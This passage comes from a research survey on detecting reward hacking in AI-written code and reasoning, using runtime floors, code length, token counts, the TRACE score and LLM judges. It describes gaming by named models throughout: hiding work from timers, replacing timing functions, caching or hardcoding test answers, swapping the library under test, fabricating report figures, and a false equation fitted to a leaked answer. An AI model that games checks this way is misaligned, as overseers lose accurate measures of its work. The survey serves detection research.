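*CANN Bench* uses the same formula for Huawei's Ascend chips. Six units on the chip compute or move data at the same time, and the slowest sets the floor. The benchmark doesn't cap scores at 1, but it flags any time below the floor for review. A time far enough below the floor can make the score negative, although the paper justifies leaving scores uncapped by saying that the formula stays well-defined there and simply grows past 1. For example, if the floor is 50 µs and the baseline takes 80 µs, a kernel that reports 10 µs scores 30 / (−40 + 30), or −3. A reviewer who searched for scores above 1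 would miss it, so comparing times directly with the floor is safer.

### Speedup is a poor substitute

Most kernel benchmarks report speedup over a reference program, which is much easier to measure than distance from a floor. For kernels that NVIDIA's agents wrote, *SOL-ExecBench* found a correlation of only 0.10 between speedup over PyTorch and remaining distance from the floor, with both on logarithmic scales.

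The correlation is near zero because some reference programs are already efficient and others are extremely wasteful. If every reference were equally far from its floor, the correlation would be −1, because doubling a kernel's speed would always halve the remaining distance. Speedup correlates at 0.81 with the share of the gap between reference and floor that a kernel has closed, so it does indicate progress, but it is almost useless for judging how close the kernel is to an impossible time.

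The same speedup can therefore be impossible on one task and unremarkable on another. If the reference takes 1.5 times the minimum possible time, no legitimate kernel can run twice as fast as the reference. On KernelBench's 50 larger tasks, Huang and colleagues found that PyTorch took on average about 55 times the minimum. A 50-fold speedup on a typical task in this group would be surprising but physically possible.

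Even a reference program that does no needless work can be a weak baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* reports that GPT-5.5's kernels seemed to be 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. But PyTorch was doing 32-bit matrix multiplication without the tensor cores. One line of code lets it use them through TF32, a format that keeps fewer digits of each number. With that line added and the benchmark's hidden tests applied, the kernels averaged 0.88 times PyTorch's speed.

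Most of the drop came from the better baseline, not from catching gaming. On tasks that chain several operations, the better baseline alone cut the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. The tests mattered more on single operations such as ReLU, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before any change to the baseline.

### Which exploits would a floor expose?

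NVIDIA's agents often tried to game *SOL-ExecBench*. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. Four exploits account for 560 of these, and the rest were rarer tricks such as hiding work on extra program threads. The rejections came from checks on the running program and from an LLM judge that read the code, so the last column of the table is inferred from how each exploit works.

| Exploit | Rejected | Share of all submissions | Would the time fall below a floor? |
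|---|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade: calculating with fewer digits than the task specifies | 259 | 6.4% | Only if the floor assumes the original format and arithmetic sets it |
| Monkey patching: replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Only if the false time is low enough |
| Stream injection: running work in a queue that the timer doesn't watch | 100 | 2.5% | Usually |
| Cached output: storing a result and returning it during timing | 67 | 1.6% | Usually if arithmetic sets the floor, otherwise often not |

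Stream injection is the easiest to expose, because the timer may capture almost none of the work, as happened with CUDA-L1's timing gap. In one variant, an agent used a CUDA graph, which records a series of GPU operations once so that a program can replay them with little overhead. The kernel ran during the recording but in a different queue, so it filled the output with correct answers without becoming part of the recording. Each timed replay then did nothing and took almost no time. A kernel that hid only half its work this way might still take longer than the floor.

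Returning a cached output is faster than the floor on some tasks but not others. The agents typically copied the stored result into place. In the matrix example, this means reading about 34 million bytes and writing the same number, which takes 0.02 ms, or a seventh of the floor. For ReLU, the copying kernel reads a stored array and writes one of the same size. A kernel that actually computes ReLU moves just as much data, so the copy can't be faster than the floor.

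This is a large gap in the method, because data movement sets the minimum runtime for many tasks, including 63% of the 1,060 test cases in *CANN Bench*.

Whether the floor reveals a precision downgrade depends on the number format used to calculate it. The H100's tensor cores handle TF32 at about half the BF16 rate, so the floor for the matrix example would be about 0.28 ms in TF32. A kernel that secretly switched to BF16 and reached 70% of the peak rate would take about 0.2 ms, which is below the TF32 floor but well above the BF16 one.

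Using fewer digits isn't always clearly gaming. *SOL-ExecBench* allows it on some tasks if the result stays accurate enough, and *KernelBench-Verified* treats TF32 as the normal way to run 32-bit matrix multiplication. Whether it counts as gaming depends on the rules of the task, so timing can't settle the question. Using fewer digits was the most common reason for rejection, so a good part of the 14.5% depends on what a benchmark's rules allow.

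### A floor used as a detector

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* flagged any kernel whose runtime was more than 10% below its floor. The 10% margin allowed for measurement noise. The paper's agents could use 16-bit arithmetic on 32-bit tasks, so it calculated the floors for 16-bit arithmetic to avoid flagging kernels just for using it.

The check seldom fired because most gamed kernels were not fast enough to trigger it. An LLM judge that read the code found many more of them. With one set of tools, GPT-5.2's average speedup over PyTorch was 2.85 after all the filters and would have been 5.34 without the judge. Gaming would have nearly doubled the apparent speedup, but the average would still have been below the 7.46 that the floors allowed.

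Many of these kernels skipped only part of the work. Some left out a single step, such as adding a constant to each column, which saved only that step's time. Others computed part of the output and filled the rest with zeros. If a correct kernel would take twice the minimum time, a gamed one can skip almost half of the work and still have a physically possible runtime.

### When the floor is wrong

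A legitimate kernel can also run below a floor if the calculation overstates the work. SOLAR uses the shapes of arrays but not their values, so it misses savings that depend on the values. For example, if the first matrix in the Stanford example were diagonal, like the one in the last section, the row-scaling shortcut would take about 0.02 ms, against a floor of 0.138 ms for the full multiplication. The kernel that copies a stored answer takes the same time, so comparing runtime with the floor doesn't distinguish a legitimate shortcut from a cheat. Tasks whose answer simplifies to a constant cause the same problem.

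Changing the order of operations can also save work. Suppose a program has to multiply two 4096 by 4096 matrices and a vector. Multiplying the matrices first takes about 137 billion operations. Multiplying the vector by one matrix and then by the other takes about 67 million and gives the same answer apart from rounding. Huang and colleagues examined a chain of four arrays from DeepSeek's attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates words to one another. The best of the five possible orders took about half as many operations as working from left to right, so a floor based on the left-to-right order could be twice as high as it should be. SOLAR can search through the orders, but whoever sets the floor has to use the result.

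Matrix multiplication can be done in fewer than 2N³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to replace eight half-size multiplications with seven and some extra additions. Using his method once would lower the minimum arithmetic time in the Stanford example to about 0.12 ms. The extra data movement and rounding error make this unattractive in practice, so 0.138 ms remains a sensible limit. But that limit applies to the standard method, and a new algorithm could beat it without gaming the verifier.

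The hardware figures can be wrong in either direction. The H100 has about 50 megabytes of cache, and data left there by an earlier run doesn't have to be read from main memory, so a legitimate kernel timed in a loop could beat the memory part of the floor. *SOL-ExecBench* prevents this by overwriting 256 megabytes of GPU memory before each timed run, which clears the cache.

A floor taken from a data sheet may also be too low. The H100's advertised peak is based on a clock speed of about 1,830 MHz, but testers often fix the clock at a lower speed to get consistent results. At 1,500 MHz, the floor for the matrix example rises to about 0.17 ms. A reported time of 0.15 ms would satisfy the Stanford guideline but would be impossible on that machine.

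Huang and colleagues report that no program in their tests ran below SOLAR's floors. This is limited evidence that the floors are correct, because most of the programs ran far above them. PyTorch took 4 to 55 times the floor on average, depending on the KernelBench level, and the best available kernels for *SOL-ExecBench* took 10 to 36 times the floor, depending on the category. A floor could therefore be several times too high without any of these programs running below it. The kernels most likely to run below such a floor are unusually good ones, so the check could flag an honest engineer's best work.

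Errors of this kind make the flag much less useful. No honest kernel would fall below a perfect floor, so a single reliable measurement below it would prove that something was wrong. Suppose instead that 10% of gamed kernels and 4% of honest ones fall below the floor. The flag then multiplies the odds of gaming by only 2.5. If 14.5% of all kernels are gamed, a flagged kernel has about a 30% chance of being gamed. If better floors cut the share of honest kernels flagged from 4% to 0.1%, that chance rises to about 94%.

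## What does code length say about hardcoded answers and stubs?

Hardware limits set a minimum runtime for a kernel, but code length has no comparable minimum. No general method can find the shortest program that computes a given function, so in practice a reviewer can only compare a solution's length with that of other solutions. This comparison is hard to interpret because gaming a test suite can make the code shorter or longer, depending on the method.

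### Stubs, early exits and deletions

A stub is short because it leaves out the work. *SimHack* (2026) ranks training problems by how strongly rewarding a gamed answer to one of them would spread gaming to the others. One of its three highest-ranked problems produced a function like this:

```python
def min_steps(n):
    if n == 1:
        return 0
    return n
```

The exercise starts with one letter on a screen and asks for the fewest copy and paste operations that turn it into n letters, where each copy takes everything on the screen. The right answer is the sum of the prime factors of n. Returning n is therefore correct for every prime number and for 4, and the first mistake comes at 6, where five operations are enough. A correct program isn't much longer:

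```python
def min_steps(n):
    total, d = 0, 2
    while n > 1:
        while n % d == 0:
            total += d
            n //= d
        d += 1
    return total
```

The first function has half as many lines. Two honest programmers could easily differ by that much, so a low line count is very weak evidence of gaming on an exercise this small.

An early exit can be even shorter. Many test runners report success with an exit code of zero, so a submission that ends the process with that code before the tests run can pass any task in one line. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) manually checked 200 submissions it had labelled as exit-code gaming and found every label correct. But the same line can also appear at the top of a full-length program, where it barely changes the length.

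Deleting code can also satisfy a test suite. Kali, a repair tool for C programs, can only delete or skip code. Its makers built it to see how far deletion alone would get, because other repair tools often "fixed" programs by removing features. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example of a correct deletion in PHP's function for comparing parts of strings. Kali's patch has the same effect as the developers' own fix, which removed an entire `if` statement.

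### Hardcoded tables

Hardcoding adds text for every case it stores. *X-Coder* (2026) inspected 700 answers that a model gave to contest problems after reinforcement learning and found a gaming pattern in 60. Of these, 56 stored sample inputs and outputs, and only four gave a constant or a similarly trivial guess, so searching for very short programs would have targeted the rarer pattern.

Of the 60 programs, 59 failed the hidden tests. The only one that passed contained a complete, correct algorithm as well as stored samples, which served no purpose. A check for stored tables would have wrongly flagged this program.

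The lookup-table compiler from SpecBench gives a rough idea of how fast a table grows with the number of tests. SpecBench tasks have 59 visible tests on average. If the compiler task had about that many, the table's 2,900 lines come to roughly 50 per test. At that rate, a table for 160 tests would be about as long as the 7,900-line compiler from the same run.

Genuine compilers also vary widely in length. Zhao and colleagues examined another compiler, with 186,000 lines, that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The 7,900-line compiler is shorter partly because it is less complete, and it passed only 43% of the held-out tests.

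### How much can a short program store?

Code length is conclusive in one case, when a program is too short to contain the answers. If a test suite checks 1,000 unpredictable 32-bit answers, storing them takes 32,000 bits, or 4,000 bytes. A 300-byte program contains only 2,400 bits, so there are at most 2²⁴⁰⁰ such programs, compared with 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers. Each program produces at most one list for a given set of inputs. If the answers were random, the chance that even one 300-byte program could produce them all would therefore be at most 2²⁴⁰⁰ / 2³²⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻²⁹⁶⁰⁰.

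A short program can reproduce a task's answers by doing the task, because the answers follow from it, but the program is too small to contain them. A 300-byte program that passes all 1,000 tests must therefore either compute the answers or fetch them from somewhere. If it has nowhere to fetch them from, its shortness is evidence that it computes them, not the sign of gaming that short solutions are usually suspected to be. This is the description-length argument.

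The argument assumes that the answers are unpredictable, that there are many of them, and that the program has no access to stored results. The space needed for storage falls quickly when either of the first two assumptions fails:

| Test suite | Space needed to store the answers |
|---|---|
| 1,000 unpredictable 32-bit numbers | 4,000 bytes |
| 1,000 yes/no answers, evenly split | 125 bytes |
| 1,000 yes/no answers, 95% of them "no" | about 36 bytes |
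| 3 unpredictable 32-bit numbers | 12 bytes |

A 300-byte program has room for all 1,000 yes/no answers and some code to read them. If 95% of the answers are "no", a function that always returns "no" passes 950 tests without storing any answers. Similarly, in the copy-and-paste exercise, the wrong function would pass most of the tests in a suite that happened to test mostly prime numbers. A verifier that checks only whether a list is in order accepts any ordered list, so an empty list could pass the sorting tests.

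When a task has few tests, a table of hardcoded answers can be shorter than a program that solves the task. A 32-bit number written in decimal takes about 11 characters with its comma, so a 300-byte table holds around 27 answers, or fewer if it also stores the inputs. MBPP has three tests per task, far fewer than that.

Fetching defeats the argument completely, because the code stays the same length however many tests there are. Suppose the agent's folder contains a file of test cases:

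```python
import json
def solve(x):
    for case in json.load(open("test_cases.json")):
        if case["input"] == x:
            return case["output"]
```

These five lines work for ten cases or ten thousand. Other examples are the program that o3 wrote for METR's prefix-sum task, which searched the grader's memory for the answer, and a C compiler that passes its input to a compiler already on the machine. Code length measures only what the agent submitted, not what the submission reads or calls.

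### Four gamed patches from GSO

*GSO* (2025) is a benchmark in which coding agents try to make real software libraries faster. Its reference patches, written by human experts, change 4 to 15 times as many lines as those in earlier benchmarks, so one might expect a gamed patch to stand out as small. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that gaming became rarer as the required speedup rose, and they describe four gamed patches on the benchmark's blog.

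One task concerned Hugging Face's Datasets library, which lets a user select rows of a table by number. If the numbers are consecutive, the library can take a single slice, which is about 100 times faster than collecting the rows one at a time. The expert's patch checks that the numbers are consecutive by comparing each one with a counter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checks only the first, middle and last numbers. The list [0, 1, 2, 7, 4] passes that check, so the library returns rows 0 to 4, which include row 3 instead of the requested row 7.

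Code length alone would not have raised suspicion here, because Claude's check takes six lines while the expert's comparison fits in one expression. The amount of data read is a much better sign, because no correct check can confirm that a million arbitrary numbers are consecutive after reading only three of them.

Another task was to speed up Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types. Creating certain types was slow because Pydantic gathered the whole call stack to find which module had requested the new type. The developers changed a single call to fetch only the entry Pydantic needed. A Gemini model instead deleted the code that found the module and registered the new type there. This made creating the types almost instant, but Python could no longer save them to a file with its standard `pickle` tool, which the tests didn't check.

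A search for small patches would miss this one, because the correct fix is smaller. Counting lines added minus lines removed would have given a hint, since the patch mostly deletes code. But that count would also flag a legitimate clean-up or a correct repair like the one in PHP.

The task for NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, was to speed up the exponential function. GPT-5 replaced the function with one that calculates the results for all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs the first time it runs and looks them up afterwards. The table would take hundreds of thousands of characters to write out, but the patch builds it in about a dozen lines using NumPy's original function.

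The expert added specialised code for 16-bit numbers and a way to choose the right version for each processor. A patch of a dozen lines might well have looked too short by comparison, so length would have been most useful in this case, but the charge of gaming is also most debatable here. The table covers every possible 16-bit input, so it doesn't just store answers to the tests, and tables like this are a common way to speed up a program. Shetty and Jain object that the patch helps only the default 16-bit case that some tests use, and that it replaces a core NumPy function with a Python wrapper that loses some of the original's behaviour. Those are good reasons to reject the patch, but they have little to do with hardcoding.

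The remaining patch came from o3, which added an 18-line file that Python runs automatically at startup. The file removed the copy of NumPy under test from Python's search path, loaded another copy that was already installed, and put a faster function into it. The benchmark then timed that copy instead of the one o3 was supposed to improve. Eighteen lines is an ordinary length for a patch, so a reviewer would be more likely to notice the file's name than its length.

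### Listing cases instead of stating a rule

The train puzzles that Helff and colleagues gave to language models allow a direct comparison between a rule and a table. The model had to write its answer in a logic notation where ":-" means "if". An honest answer and the start of a gamed one look like this:

```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).

eastbound(train0).
eastbound(train1).
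```

The rule takes 47 characters and each listed train takes 18, so the list is shorter for two trains and longer for three or more. GPT-5-mini listed ten trains in one answer, which takes about 180 characters, nearly four times the length of this simple rule. But harder puzzles need longer rules, so length alone doesn't show whether an answer is a hardcoded list. GPT-5 disguised its table better by writing it in the form of a general rule, which applied to any train containing one of a list of named cars.

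Helff and colleagues exposed both kinds by giving every train and car a new name, leaving properties such as colour unchanged, and checking the same answer again. The renamed puzzle is logically equivalent to the original, so a rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions `train0` fails because that name no longer exists. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. The method needs only the final answer, so it works on models whose reasoning is hidden.

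In 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 gave four shortcut answers and GPT-5-nano gave 368. The researchers' online *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* now covers 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Thirty produced no shortcuts, and nine produced more than ten. Eight of those nine use OpenAI models, although the newer GPT-5.4 Mini produced no shortcuts.

A training experiment supports the idea that the verifier causes the problem. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. The first copy's scores on the two checks separated at around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale, while the second copy's scores stayed together. But RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts, even with a weak check. OLMo-3 32B, also trained with RLVR, produced no shortcuts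 in the 1,000 puzzles, while a successor trained for longer produced 13.

Renaming reveals only answers that depend on names. If all the eastbound trains happen to have a short car, a rule about short cars passes both checks even when the intended rule is about colour.

### Looking for the stored answers

A reviewer can also look for hardcoding in the text of the program. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, extracts the numbers and strings from a patch and compares them with those in the tests. A person or model then has to judge each match, because values such as 0 or a standard error message are common, while an exact expected output or an odd checksum is hard to explain innocently. *Countdown-Code* (2026) covers both the long and the short form of gaming without measuring length, by flagging programs that copy values from the visible tests and programs that simply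 return a fixed value such as True.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) make the most direct comparison of detection methods in *EvilGenie*. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest tasks, and put each in a folder with a file of test cases and a script to run them. The agent could read and edit everything in the folder, but it wasn't told that 30% of the tests, up to ten, had been held out.

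Hardcoding was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. GPT-5, working in OpenAI's Codex, did it once, Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code did it three times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI never did. The other nine problems had some tests that contradicted the task or rejected valid answers, and on these GPT-5 hardcoded four times, Claude three times and Gemini twice. Claude also gave 30 "heuristic" solutions to the problems with sound tests. These are programs that have some real structure but don't solve the general case, such as one that tries every possibility for small inputs and returns 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count heuristics as misbehaviour but not as clear gaming.

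They compared three ways to detect gaming, and people reviewed the programs that any of them flagged:

| Method | What it found | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 programs passed only the visible tests: 7 gamed, 3 heuristic | The other 4 were honest but slow or missed an edge case; 3 of Claude's heuristics passed every test |
| Detection of edited test files | On sound problems, Gemini changed the test script once and deleted test files five times | All six programs were correct; the method can't see hardcoding |
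| GPT-5 as LLM judge | On sound problems, every known case of gaming | One honest program flagged; on the nine flawed problems, two wrongly flagged and two missed |

The judge saw the problem and the finished program but not the tests. That explains some of its mistakes on the flawed problems, where a program that matched a wrong test could look like an honest error. Its near-perfect record on the sound problems is limited evidence, because the Codex and Claude submissions used to score the judges included only about a dozen gamed programs. Reviewers also did not check every program that all the methods had passed, so a gamed program that they all missed would count as honest. Contest programs are also short, so a judge has much less to read than it would in a large codebase.

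Held-out tests missed some gaming for a different reason. Claude tended to store only some of the answers, and some of its hardcoded programs failed even the visible tests. A strict verifier would have given those programs no reward, but they matter for measuring how often a model tries to cheat.

### How long are honest patches?

Researchers have compared the length of agents' patches with that of human ones, mostly on SWE-bench, where the task is to fix real issues in open-source Python projects. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 passing patches from 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 of these issues. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but most of the extra edits added tests or documentation. Counting only code, the ratio was 0.86, which means the median model changed less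 code than the developers.

Other comparisons also give mixed results on whether automated patches are shorter or longer than human ones. Successful patches from *MemRepair* (2026), a system that repairs security flaws, averaged 24 lines on one benchmark, compared with 70 for human developers, and 17 lines on another, compared with 10. On the second, the system tended to add explicit safety checks, some of them redundant. Chen and Jiang (2024), in *Evaluating Software Development Agents*, compared ten agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that some wrote patches close in size to the developers' while others wrote far larger ones, even for issues they resolved. A patch can therefore be unusually long or short because of the agent that wrote it, so it makes sense to compare it with the same agent's other patches as well as with a human one.

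Patch sizes are also very skewed. In *DUPLEX* (2026), successful patches by the agent mini-swe-agent with one model had a median size of 6,723 bytes and a mean of 78,026. A few huge patches can raise the mean so much that a typical patch looks abnormally small beside it, so the median is a safer reference.

Much of this length has little to do with whether the patch works. *Refine After Generation* (2026) describes a tool that shortens finished patches. It cut the average size from 242% above the reference patches to 4% above, and in almost every setting the agents solved at least as many tasks as before. Shortening a patch also doesn't seem to reduce overfitting to the tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues studied automatic repairs of 998 faulty student programs, using two independent test suites for each program. Repairs that passed one suite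 often broke behaviour that the other tested, and removing unnecessary edits did not reduce this problem.

None of these studies tests whether unusually short or long patches are more likely to be gamed, and no other published work appears to have done so. The closest is a side experiment by Goel and colleagues, who tested whether the size of a block of changed code predicts that it lies outside every function the developers had edited. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen outside block ranks above a randomly chosen inside one, so guessing would score 0.5. Size scored 0.478, while removing each block and rerunning the tests to see whether the patch still worked scored 0.718.

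That experiment was about unnecessary code, so its results might not hold for gaming. GSO would be a good benchmark for testing this, because it already has an expert's patch for every task and a verdict from GPT-5 on whether each attempt was gamed.

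## Do few tokens or few tool calls reveal a shortcut?

Token counts can miss a model that skipped the work, even though they and tool-call counts might seem more direct checks than code length or runtime. A model can write a long chain of thought about an answer it already has.

Wang and colleagues trained models on the same mathematics problems with and without a loophole, and tracked the length of the chain of thought during training. Length changed in much the same way in both cases, so it did not reveal when a model began to exploit the loophole. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far training has moved a model from its starting point, did not reveal it either.

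In one of their examples, the problem asks how many ways seven books can stand on a shelf if some must be together and others apart. The prompt began with the answer, 48, as though it were the problem number. The gaming model worked through the arrangement and wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, so the model had used a false equation to make its wrong formula give the right answer. Writing that equation took no fewer tokens than writing a true one would have.

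This negative result comes from small models, and the training setup capped their mathematics responses at 1,024 tokens, which left little room for lengths to differ. The comparison was also between whole models, so the shortest responses to a particular problem could still be gamed more often than the rest.

In the artificial data for *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), gamed responses to coding problems were shorter than honest ones, with a median of 805 words against about 1,080. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both kinds, and its instructions set target lengths, with a separate adjustment for honest responses because Claude tended to overrun. The gap is therefore weak evidence about real gaming. Because of it, a detector could score well on this data partly by learning to spot short responses.

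### The TRACE score

Wang and colleagues propose measuring how early in its chain of thought a model could already have earned the reward. They call this the TRACE score, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. The calculation starts with a finished response and goes as follows:

1. Cut the chain of thought at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. At each cut, add a marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model has to answer at once.
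3. Estimate the expected reward at each cut. For mathematics, this is the fraction of five sampled answers that the verifier accepts. For code, it is the fraction of tests that a single program passes, or 1 if the program exploits a faulty reward rule.
4. Plot the expected reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.

The score is the integral of R(t) from t = 0 to t = 1, where R(t) is the expected reward after a fraction t of the reasoning. The score lies between 0 and 1 when the reward does.

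Suppose that two responses to the same problem both contain 800 tokens of reasoning and both earn the reward. With invented values, the results might look like this:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.325 |
| Gamed response | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

Each score comes from averaging the rewards at the start and end of each quarter, then averaging the four results. For the honest response, this is (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 4, or 0.325. The token counts are identical, but the gaming model could have answered almost at the start.

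The threshold is the average score of the initial model, before reinforcement learning. If that average were 0.45, only the second response would count as gamed. The rationale is that the initial model mostly earns rewards on easy problems, which need little thought. A trained model that needs an even smaller share of its reasoning on harder problems has probably found another way to earn the reward.

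The TRACE score depends on proportions, so padding doesn't help a gaming model avoid detection. If the model has its answer within 200 tokens of reasoning and then pads the reasoning to 800, its token count looks more normal, but its TRACE score goes up.

### How well the score worked

Wang and colleagues planted four loopholes, two in mathematics and two in code:

| | Leaked answer | Faulty reward rule |
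|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The prompt begins with the correct answer, which looks like a problem number | The verifier also accepts any negative number |
| Code | The prompt includes a correct solution and tells the model not to use it | The verifier also accepts any program containing "else" |

The models were mostly Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and were trained on about 24,000 mathematics problems or 896 coding problems. A model counted as gaming once it earned more reward than a counterpart trained without the loophole.

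Individual responses were labeled with counterfactual tests, which change the loophole and check whether the model still succeeds. When the loophole was a leaked answer, the test replaced that answer with a wrong one. If the model then failed, it had been relying on the leak. When the loophole was a faulty reward rule, the test graded the response again with the fault removed.

Wang and colleagues mainly compared their method with LLM judges that read the chain of thought, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for mathematics and a 32-billion-parameter one for code. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are gamed) and recall (the share of gamed responses that are flagged). They report F1 gains of more than 65% over the judge in mathematics and more than 30% in code.

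Those tests mixed responses from gaming and honest models. Finding the gamed responses of a single model is harder, but the TRACE score did well there too. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers, the score's F1 was close to 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the judge. In code, the score's F1 was about 0.6, and the judge's stayed below 0.1. Once the model had learned to game, the score's F1 still exceeded 0.8 when only a quarter of the mathematics problems had leaked answers, or when half had a faulty verifier.

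The negative-number loophole shows why the judges struggled. Some models reasoned as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer, so a judge saw ordinary reasoning. But when Wang and colleagues cut that reasoning short, the models gave negative answers even at the early cuts.

Newer judges might close some of the gap. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models as judges on six collections of gamed and honest responses, one of which is also called TRACE but is unrelated to the score. The best judge rated a random gamed response as more likely to be gamed than a random honest one about 96% of the time. This doesn't show that these judges would beat the TRACE score on hidden gaming, because the test is different and much of the gaming in it is more open than a stray minus sign.

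### Looking for an unknown loophole

The score might also help a developer find an unnoticed loophole. Wang and colleagues took responses from the model trained on partly leaked data and used k-means clustering to sort them into two groups by TRACE score alone. They showed samples from both groups to a language model and asked how the groups differed. It identified the leaked problem numbers. When they formed the groups from the judge's verdicts instead, the language model didn't find the leak.

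However, the language model's prompt in this experiment included an almost exact description of the loophole, saying that gaming cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts". The result is good evidence that the TRACE score groups the leaked problems together, but much weaker evidence that a language model would recognise a loophole it had not been told about.

### When an early answer is innocent

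A model can reach the right answer early for reasons other than gaming. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns an expected reward of 0.25. Wang and colleagues found that models relied less on their chain of thought when trained on multiple-choice questions and on logic puzzles with few possible answers. They suspect that the models were guessing. A model can also reach the answer early on any question it can answer in one step, since it then writes the reasoning after it already has the answer.

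Overthinking has a similar effect. Suppose an honest model solves the problem in the first quarter of its reasoning and spends the rest checking. The expected rewards might be 0, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a TRACE score of 0.825. That is far above the invented threshold of 0.45, so TRACE would wrongly flag the model. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much training raises the score on problems known to have no loopholes, and adjusting the threshold to match, but they haven't tested this.

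If the initial model already games some problems, its average score is too high and the threshold lets more gaming through. The proposed remedy is to calculate the threshold from a small set of problems believed to be clean, or to use a percentile instead of the average. Both would take some care to set up, and neither appears in the experiments.

The planted loopholes were also very easy to use. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 in place of 12. All the models still learned the trick, but they took longer and had to write the calculation in their chain of thought, where the judge could see it. A loophole that takes some work to use would presumably also lower the TRACE score, because the model could not earn the reward before doing that work. The two methods may therefore complement each other, with the score detecting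 effortless gaming and a judge detecting gaming that the model has to spell out.

The method also works only if there is a chain of thought to truncate, so Wang and colleagues had to leave out the small model that stopped reasoning once it had learned the "else" trick. A plain token count would have helped with that model, because a sudden stop in reasoning is easy to notice.

### Guesses that happen to be right

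The loopholes above were artificial, but final-answer grading has a natural one because it accepts lucky or half-justified guesses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They looked for solutions that replaced the essential step with guessing, recall or trial and error.

In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that it matched, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its solution didn't rule them out.

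A panel of LLM judges flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. Those percentages include wrong answers, which would earn no reward. Among correct answers, the share with a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 23.7%.

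Individual verdicts are less reliable than these totals might suggest. Specialists with PhDs labelled 300 of the solutions, and the panel agreed with them about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts they found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered sound. Ren and colleagues also used the specialists' labels to correct earlier results from a single judge. For the three strongest models in the original set, this raised the estimated shortcut rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry.

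Some verdicts are also debatable. In the paper's main example, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers around it, and multiplied the primes it found until a set of six matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory. But the product has only one factorisation into primes, so if the primality tests were sound, a match proves the answer is right and the search is a good way to solve the problem.

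*Right Answer, Wrong Method* doesn't compare the lengths of flagged and clean solutions, so it doesn't show whether a token count would have found the guesses. The kinds of shortcut suggest that shortcuts aren't consistently short. Guessing a formula or an answer accounts for 69% of the flagged solutions in mathematics and nearly 80% in physics and chemistry, and a guess needs few tokens. Numerical search and enumeration account for another 16% in mathematics, and they can go on for a long time.

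Models may also guess only after a real attempt has failed. One problem asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck on the forces, then wrote that it remembered the curve as a parabola and added a two-line justification. Its response contains the failed derivation as well as the guess, so it may not be short. The TRACE score could be high or low, depending on whether the model would have recalled the parabola if forced to answer at the start.

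A test with different instructions supports the idea that models make many of their guesses on problems they would otherwise fail to solve. On a smaller set of hard problems, Ren and colleagues told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So for most of the correct answers that were lost, the models had no shortcut-free solution of any length.

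### Counting tool calls

Tool calls look more promising, because an agent that copies an answer skips the calls that would have produced it, as o3 did in the log-searching task that Thaman describes. Another task in the same benchmark has five steps, from preparing data to training and evaluating a model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions, which required only that a report contain three numbers and that a model file exist. It then made up the numbers and saved an empty file.

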